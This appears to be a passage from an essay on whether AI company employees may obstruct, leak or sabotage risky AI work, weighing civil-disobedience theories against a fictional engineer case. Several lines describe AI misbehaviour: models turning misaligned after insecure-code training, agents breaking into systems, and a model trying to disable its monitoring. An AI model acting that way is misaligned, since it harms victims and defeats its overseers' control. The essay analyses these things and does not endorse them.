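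An employee of an AI company could imitate the Plowshares activists by breaking one server in the lobby and waiting for the police. That would be a symbolic protest, much like a sit-in but with minor property damage. It wouldn't stop a model, and if she wants to do enough damage to stop one, the Plowshares example no longer applies to her.

### Environmental sabotage

Most philosophical discussion of damage that is actually meant to stop something concerns the environment. In *Ecosabotage and Civil Disobedience* (1990), Michael Martin argued that environmental sabotage doesn't usually fit the standard definition of civil disobedience. He thought its good consequences might still justify it in some cases, but that its advocates had not yet shown this for any actual case.

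Jennifer Welchman argued in *Is Ecosabotage Civil Disobedience?* (2001) that the definition was too narrow because it left out people who obstruct a wrong without trying to persuade anyone. She thought civil disobedients could sometimes use covert sabotage, threats and even assault to frustrate an injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "too hasty", since civility seems to require nonviolence. Martin's approach is clearer because it doesn't stretch the word "civil" to cover an act that might be right even if it isn't civil.

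The Swedish writer Andreas Malm made the most widely read case for sabotage in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021). He argued that decades of peaceful climate protest had not cut emissions fast enough, and that activists should start damaging the equipment that produces them. He accepted that this is violence but thought it very different from violence against people, which he rejected. He also pointed out that movements people now admire, such as the campaign for women's votes in Britain, destroyed a lot of property.

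Malm's argument is persuasive because anyone can calculate how much carbon dioxide a pipeline's oil will produce. But buyers may get the same oil elsewhere, and a saboteur can't be sure that nobody will be hurt. In 1987 a saw blade at a California timber mill hit a metal spike that somebody had put in a log. The blade shattered and nearly killed a worker named George Alexander.

An employee at an AI company faces both of these problems and also lacks the reliable calculation. Her forecast is disputed, a rival may release a similar model, and she may not know who would get hurt.

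### Blocking something and breaking it

Obstruction keeps others from using something but leaves it intact, and it normally ends when the people obstructing go away. Obstruction is easier to justify than destruction because others can still overrule it.

Outside activists have so far relied mainly on obstruction and hunger strikes. In February 2025 police arrested three members of Stop AI who had blocked the entrance to OpenAI's office in San Francisco. In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old from San Francisco, was due to serve 14 days in jail after a conviction over an AI protest, according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026).

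Obstruction can also harm people directly. The previous month a San Francisco jury convicted seven pro-Palestinian protesters of false imprisonment for shutting down traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge in 2024, but could not agree on a felony charge, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Golden Gate Bridge protesters found guilty on lesser charges* (2026) reports. Drivers stuck on a bridge can't leave, and people who block an office should make sure staff can get out and ambulances can get in.

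In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. The two in London wanted DeepMind's chief executive to say that the company would stop releasing frontier models if its competitors did too. All three ended their strikes without getting what they asked for. Gandhi thought that hunger strikes were coercive and violent, but that a fast could also be nonviolent moral pressure. The DeepMind strikes were closer to moral pressure, because the strikers asked only for a conditional promise and harmed nobody's health but their own.

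An employee can obstruct a project without physically blocking it. Suppose a training run can't start until she logs in and approves it, and she openly refuses. If her manager can ask someone else, this is ordinary refusal. But if nobody else can log in and she won't hand over control, she is locking the company out of its own system. In 2008 Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, refused to give his supervisors the passwords to its network because he didn't trust them with it. The network kept running, and he eventually gave the passwords to the mayor. A jury convicted him in 2010 and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison, although he had broken no equipment.

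### What counts as damage when there are copies

Deleting one of several copies of a model is unlike burning the only copy of a manuscript, because the company can restore the model from another copy. The physical loss is close to nothing, but engineers may lose days checking what else the person changed. A sensible measure of damage to an AI system is therefore what people can no longer do, for how long, and how much work and money they need to recover.

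This creates a problem for anyone who hopes to prevent a disaster. If the company can easily repair the damage, the danger soon returns. If it can't, the employee has destroyed years of other people's work on her own judgment, and nobody can undo the damage if she was wrong. Even then the danger may return, because the researchers still know how they built the model and could rebuild it. Repairable damage might give a regulator a few days to act, but an employee who can reach the regulator should ask openly for that time.

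Some of the people who would suffer have nothing to do with the decision she opposes:

- Customers may depend on the same computers. A hospital that uses the company's software to read scans may have to delay treatment.
- Safety teams may lose test results and records of how the model behaved, which could be the best evidence that it is dangerous.
- As with a covert slowdown, innocent colleagues may come under suspicion and lose access to the models.

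Sabotage could also make a model more dangerous. Someone who tampers with it to make it useless may instead make it unpredictable, and the company may release it without noticing. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws. Some of the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans, which the researchers had not expected. If an employee already thinks nobody understands a model, she can't claim to know what it will do after she damages it.

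For that reason, corrupting a model is worse than breaking a machine. Engineers can see that a machine has stopped, but they may trust a corrupted model for months.

### The intern at ByteDance

In August 2024 ByteDance, which owned TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, for interfering with the training of models. This is the best-known case of an insider doing so at an AI company. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. ByteDance alleged that he was unhappy with how it had shared out resources, and the case had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The company said he had affected only a research project and that online rumours of losses above $10 million were greatly exaggerated.

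A court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for breach of contract and to forfeit all his wages, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026. By then investors had put nearly $30 million into Tian's new AI company.

Tian admits he was wrong to interfere but calls it a "vigilante act". He says he stopped another intern's programs to free computing power for other researchers, and that he disliked how this intern treated people. Former colleagues dispute his account. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) describes a document in which they say the interference affected two projects for four months, including a video-generation project important to the company's strategy, and disrupted the work of support staff.

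If Tian's account is true, he had a moral motive of a kind, but he also took it on himself to settle a quarrel among colleagues without their knowing it. If his colleagues are right, people who had done nothing to him lost months of work. He could have complained about the other intern to a manager.

There is no widely known case of an AI company employee damaging a system to prevent a catastrophe. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, since a saboteur would probably keep quiet and the company might too. But it means nobody can point to an example where such damage made people safer.

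### Destroying something to protect other people

Someone who defends destruction can start from a case that hardly anyone disputes. If a child is locked in a burning house, a neighbour may break down the door. The child's life matters more than the door, and the owner has no right to let the child die to keep the door intact. The break-in is even easier to justify if the owner started the fire. By the same reasoning, if a company is about to release a model that will kill many people, and nobody with authority will stop it, an employee may damage the model. Like Morreall's attacker, she is carrying out a rescue rather than protesting, so it doesn't matter that her act fails to meet Rawls's definition of civil disobedience.

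This argument doesn't depend on the company breaking a law. It also answers the objection that she is overriding a democratic decision, because no legislature is entitled to let a company kill people. The argument makes an absolute ban on destroying property very hard to defend.

Some courts have sympathised with similar arguments. In 2008 a British jury acquitted six Greenpeace activists who had caused £30,000 of damage to the Kingsnorth power station, and in 2019 an appeals court in Washington State ruled that a climate activist, Ken Ward, should have been allowed to argue necessity to a jury. But Brownlee notes that the appeals court did not find Ward's act necessary, and that judges have tended to reject such claims.

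Brennan's conditions for defending someone apply here too, so the threat must be real and wrongful, and the damage must be necessary and proportionate. The threat must also be imminent, and the damage must be likely to stop it.

Brownlee makes the usual exception for lawful steps that would be useless or too slow. But she also requires "parsimony", which means doing nothing more severe than the threat calls for. She thinks this limits insiders more than outsiders, because insiders have easier ways to be effective. By this standard, a safety researcher who can email a director has less excuse for causing damage than a protester from outside the company.

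Brownlee's account doesn't require an act to succeed. That is reasonable for a protest, since people can deliver a message even if the policy stays the same. It is too lenient for destruction that someone justifies as a rescue, because a neighbour who breaks down the door of the wrong house, for example, hasn't rescued anyone.

An employee may know some of what she needs to know, but seldom all of it.

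| Condition | What she may know | What she usually can't know |
|---|---|---|
| The threat is real and wrongful | The model failed a test, or an executive hid the result | Whether the fault would lead to a catastrophe |
| It is close | The release date | Whether harm would follow in days, in years or never |
| Damage is necessary | Whom she told and what they answered | Whether the board, a regulator or a colleague is about to act |
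| Damage is proportionate | What the equipment costs | Everyone who depends on the system |
| Damage is likely to work | That the work would stop for a while | Whether the company would restore the model or a rival would release its own |

The evidence on necessity is mixed. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 cases in which people openly challenged AI systems or the companies and authorities behind them. In one, British students forced the government to withdraw an algorithm that had set their exam grades. Success was often partial or reversible. The researchers chose prominent, well-documented cases, so the study can't show how often open pressure succeeds. An employee can't claim that it never does, but she can fairly say that a partial victory after two years wouldn't prevent a disaster next month.

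Likely success is the hardest condition to meet. In the earlier invented example, a project that one employee had condemned had a 14% chance of being reckless. Suppose that half of all reckless projects would cause a disaster, and that damage would prevent one such disaster in ten. The damage would then prevent a disaster in 0.7% of cases. That may be a lot when everyone's life is at stake, but the damage could also cause a disaster that wouldn't otherwise have happened, for example by leaving a hidden fault in the model or helping a careless rival to win the race. If the chance of that were 1%, the damage would make a disaster more likely overall. The employee can't tell which chance is larger.

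Better evidence would change the first figure much more than the second. If she were certain that the project was reckless, the damage would have a 5% chance of preventing a disaster. But evidence that strong could probably convince a director or a regulator too, in which case she wouldn't need to damage anything.

The last chance to intervene with a very capable AI system might come before any danger is visible, so an employee who waits until the threat is obvious may wait too long. That is a good reason to act early. But early on she is also least certain, and other people still have time to respond to a warning, so the argument supports a report to the attorney general or an open refusal much better than it supports wrecking a model.

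The conditions are easiest to meet when a system is already doing harm. Suppose an AI agent is breaking into a hospital's computers, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a manager tells the engineer on call to leave it running because the test is nearly finished. She can see the attack in the logs, she knows that switching off the agent will stop it, and the hospital can't wait for a committee to decide. She should switch it off, tell the manager and the safety team immediately, and keep the logs. Switching the agent off destroys nothing, so the company can restart it if she has misread the logs.

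## A worked example: one employee, eight possible acts

This case and its figures are fictional. An engineer works at a frontier AI company that will start a large training run in 21 days. In its published safety framework, the company promises to test before any such run whether its monitoring system detects a model trying to switch the monitoring off. She finds that nobody has run the test and that nobody outside the company knows this.

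Her evidence is 40 pages long, and three of those pages are hazardous because they describe ways past the monitoring system. Five colleagues have read all 40 pages. They all accept that nobody ran the test, but only two agree with her that starting without it would be reckless. The other three think an earlier test on a smaller model covers most of what this one would.

She emailed the head of the project on Friday. It is now Tuesday, and he hasn't answered. An internal review would take 30 days. A regulator, which in this example can postpone the run, usually answers in 15 days. She has $600,000 in unvested shares and would lose them all if she resigned or the company fired her. Her next task is to prepare the software that starts the run.

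### What the dates and the colleagues tell her

If she files with the regulator today, she should get an answer six days before the run. If she waits for the internal review to finish before filing, the answer should come on day 45, more than three weeks after the run starts. She should therefore ask for the review and file with the regulator today. She can delay filing by six days at most, because the answer to a filing on day seven would usually come after the run had begun.

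The internal review would finish nine days after the training run is due to start. It could still do some good, because a company can pause a run. She can also ask the company to delay the start by nine days. That is a small request, and she should make it in writing whatever else she does.

The split among her colleagues should make her less confident. With the accuracy figures from the earlier invented example, her alarm alone implies a 14% chance that a project is reckless. Each independent agreement from a colleague multiplies the odds by 8, and each disagreement divides them by 4.5. Two agreements and three disagreements bring the chance down to about 10%, which is still a very good reason for somebody to run the test.

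### The verdicts

The table shows what she may do today. None of the four philosophers considered a case like hers, so the verdicts are only what their premises seem to imply. "Wait" means she should hold off at least until the regulator has had time to answer.

| Act | Rawls | Dworkin | Brownlee | Delmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File with the regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refuse the task openly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
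| Join an office sit-in | Wait | Wait | Wait, though she has a right to do it | Yes, if it is peaceful |
| Publish a redacted report under her own name | Wait | Wait | Wait, though she has a right to do it | Wait |
| Publish the redacted report anonymously | No | Wait | Wait, and give her name afterwards | Wait |
| Slow the work in secret | No | No | No | No |
| Corrupt the run in secret | No | No | No | No |
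| Disable the run openly and wait for arrest | No | No | No | No |

They disagree only about the sit-in and the two ways of publishing.

### Why they disagree about the sit-in

The main question is whether breaking a law needs a special excuse while lawful channels are still open. Rawls thinks it does. He calls civil disobedience a last resort and writes that "we should be sure that it is necessary", and the engineer can't be sure before the regulator answers. Dworkin also wanted protesters to try the normal political process first. If the engineer's complaint is only that the run is too dangerous, he would treat it as a complaint about policy. *Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest* leaves it to advocates of disobedience over policy to show how a theory that both sides could use would permit it.

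Delmas holds that principled lawbreaking is "acceptable under most real-world conditions", including in democracies, and she doesn't start from a presumption against it. She would ask whether the sit-in hurts anyone and whether it is in proportion to the wrong. A few people sitting in an executive's office for an afternoon would probably pass both tests.

Even if Delmas is right about lawbreaking in general, Rawls gives this engineer better advice. She loses little by waiting, since the regulator should answer with six days to spare. If it fails her, she can still join a sit-in, and the protesters can then say they tried the regulator first.

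Brownlee's verdict has two parts because she separates having a right to do something from being right to do it. *Reply to Critics* (Brownlee 2015) argues that people have a moral right to civil disobedience whatever their cause, because they are reasoning and feeling beings with deep commitments. In her view, even a neo-Nazi who protests with enough restraint has this right, and a judge who punished him would owe him an apology for the punishment, though not for rejecting his views. She calls punishing civil disobedience at best "wrong but justifiable".

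Brownlee thinks the right protects people against interference by anyone, which would include an employer. The company could charge the engineer a modest sum towards the cost of the sit-in, since Brownlee doesn't count that as interference, but it would need a good reason to dismiss her. This seems too generous to the engineer, because dismissing her leaves her free to protest. In any case, the right doesn't help her decide whether to join, because a colleague who sat in to demand that the run start sooner would have the same right.

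### Why they disagree about publishing

All four would tell the engineer to hold back the named report for now. Brownlee adds that the engineer has a right to publish it, because Brownlee counts Edward Snowden's leak as civil disobedience and this leak would be much smaller. The right covers only restrained acts, so it could cover publishing the 37 harmless pages but not all 40.

They disagree more about the anonymous report because they differ on whether protesters need to identify themselves. Rawls sees civil disobedience as a kind of public address, which he thinks a person can't make while hiding. Dworkin classifies disobedience by the protester's conviction and strategy, and an unsigned report can still serve a strategy of persuasion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was also among the critics who rejected the demand for advance warning. Delmas accepts anonymity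 if the leaker meets her other conditions.

Brownlee takes a middle position. Following Raz, she allows a covert act if the person later admits it and explains her reasons. The philosopher Thomas Hill Jr. objected that someone can be sincere and stay silent. He imagined a Thomas More who hid his opposition to Henry VIII's takeover of the English church and suffered nothing for it. Brownlee replied that this More would be more committed to his family than to his belief about the church. She doesn't require people to speak if they have no chance to, such as on a desert island, so long as they would speak if they could. In *False Convictions and True Conscience*, Delmas (2015) asks why Brownlee calls communication necessary if people can meet the standard without communicating.

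Delmas asks a good question, and Brownlee's reply to Hill is hard on parents. But Brownlee does identify a choice the engineer would be making. If she publishes anonymously to keep $600,000 for her children, she is putting them ahead of a fuller public argument about the run. That may be the right choice, and making it wouldn't show that she is insincere about the danger.

The facts of the case give stronger reasons against anonymity than the theories do. Only six people have seen the evidence, so the company could easily guess who published it, and five innocent colleagues would come under suspicion. Readers could check from the documents that nobody ran the test, but to judge whether that matters, they would want to question the engineer about the earlier test, which they couldn't do if the engineer were anonymous.

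### What the $600,000 changes

The engineer's shares affect how much anyone can demand of her, but they don't change any verdict in the table, since an act doesn't become right because it is expensive. Filing with the regulator is enough to meet Delmas's duty to resist, and it may cost her nothing if a whistleblower law protects her. She has no duty to publish under her own name and lose the shares, even if publishing that way later becomes permissible.

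The money may also distort her judgment. The anonymous report, the slowdown and the secret corruption would all let her keep her shares if nobody found out. If she is drawn to those three, she should ask whether she wants secrecy because the plan needs it or because it protects her shares. To judge whether dissenters are sincere, Brownlee suggests similar questions about how much they gain from their cause and how closely that gain matches what they are willing to do for it.

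### Changing one fact at a time

Each row changes one fact and leaves the rest of the case as it was.

| Changed fact | Verdicts that move |
|---|---|
| The regulator has already refused to act | If it refused for lack of power, "wait" becomes "yes" once the board has had a week to postpone the run |
| All five colleagues agree with her | None |
| Nobody can separate the hazardous pages from the rest | Both reports become "no" under all four theories |
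| A rival would finish the same run a month later | None |
| The harm is certain and only days away | "Wait" becomes "yes", and openly disabling the run becomes right |

The regulator's reasons for refusing matter. If it replies that it has no power over skipped tests, that channel has failed, and she can turn to the board with two weeks to spare after its answer. If the board does nothing, the sit-in and the named report become defensible even under Rawls's theory, provided she protests against the broken promise and the secrecy, which are clear wrongs, rather than the danger of the run, which is still in dispute.

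But the regulator may have read her evidence and concluded that the earlier test was good enough. In that case the channel worked, and one more competent person disagrees with her. If the regulator's judgment is independent and as accurate as her colleagues', the chance that the project is reckless falls from about 10% to 2.5%, barely above the 2% for a project picked at random. The verdict on the reports then changes from "wait" to "no" unless she finds new evidence.

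No verdict changes when all five colleagues agree with her, although her case becomes much stronger. If they had judged independently, the chance that the project is reckless would be almost 100%. But they all read the same 40 pages, so suppose that each of them would agree with 95% of correct alarms and 70% of false ones. The chance is then about 43%. The verdicts on the sit-in and the reports were "wait" mainly because the regulator hadn't answered, and it still hasn't. Better evidence also makes the lawful acts more likely to work, because the board would find it hard to turn down six engineers who refuse the task together and ask for nine days.

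If the hazardous pages can't be separated from the rest, publishing the document would teach readers how to get past the monitoring system. Rawls says protesters must consider injury to third parties, Brownlee asks for restraint, Delmas wants careful editing, and Dworkin would object to a tactic likely to backfire. The engineer can still tell the regulator which test the company skipped and where to find the document. If that fails, she can publish one sentence under her own name saying the company skipped a test it had promised to run. Readers would have less proof, but they could ask the company for the test result.

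The rival makes her request look more reasonable, because the company could wait nine days for the review and still finish about three weeks ahead. The company might still use the rival as an excuse to hurry. The rival also makes disabling the run even harder to defend, since the same danger could return within a month. Her refusal of the task doesn't depend on what the rival does.

Delmas distinguishes harm that people deliberately impose on others from unjust results that a system produces without anyone intending them. The skipped test is much closer to deliberate harm, because somebody decided to skip it. The race between the companies is closer to an unintended result of the system. The employee couldn't end the race through any act on the list. She would need other people and a rule that binds both companies.

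Only the last change makes it right to disable the run. In that case, the run starts tomorrow and will certainly kill people by the weekend, and neither the regulator nor the review can answer in time. She should first phone the chief executive and the emergency services, since that takes minutes. If nobody acts, she should stop the run in the least destructive way she can find, for example by cutting the power without wiping anything.

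Dworkin allows coercion against a serious injustice when persuasion is hopeless, and Brownlee and Delmas would accept the act as necessary to protect people. Rawls wrote that if an appeal fails, "forceful resistance may later be entertained", but he didn't work out when. All four would probably call the act a rescue rather than civil disobedience.

She should still act openly, even though being arrested would not help prevent the harm. If she stays and explains what she has done, her colleagues will know not to restart the run, whereas if she corrupts it in secret, they may mistake the failure for a bug, fix it and start again. She is also unlikely to be the only person who can act. If the harm really is certain, she can probably convince a colleague of that and get help switching the run off.

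### Mistakes of judgement

If she publishes under her own name and loses $600,000, people should believe that she means what she says, but they could easily mistake her sincerity for evidence that she is right about whether the earlier test covers the same ground. The three colleagues who disagree with her may be just as sincere. They dispute a fact about two tests, and Brownlee points out that we can think people wrong about a fact, such as the shape of the Earth, without thinking they have done anything morally wrong. If the engineer decides they must be cowards or careerists, she will stop listening to the people most able to correct her.

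She would also be wrong to treat the unanswered email as an exhausted channel. The head of the project has had only two working days to reply and may be on holiday. She hasn't yet asked for the review, written to the board or filed with the regulator. Waiting until day ten for his reply would be a worse mistake, because the regulator, at its usual pace, would then answer four days after the start.

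The 21-day countdown can also mislead her. It ends when a training run starts, and people may be just as safe on day 22 as on day 20. She should find out when the run would first have an irreversible effect. If that is two months away, she has time for the review and a second complaint.

Disabling the run and waiting for the police is more honest than corrupting the run in secret, but it doesn't make up for the damage, even if the person planning it feels that it does. Sending her to jail doesn't give her colleagues back the months of work they lost, and if the run was sound, stopping it was still a mistake.

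With four theories to choose from, people are also tempted to pick, for each act, whichever one supports what they already want to do. The engineer could follow Delmas on the sit-in and Dworkin on anonymity, for example. She can check for this by imagining that one of the three colleagues who disagree with her wants to break the same rule to speed up the run, because he thinks delay is the greater danger. If she wouldn't accept a premise as justification for his act, she shouldn't use it to justify hers.

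The head of the project can also make a mistake, by telling the board that most of the colleagues who read her evidence disagree with her. That is true, but those three colleagues have only given their opinion of what the test would show, and he could run it to find out.
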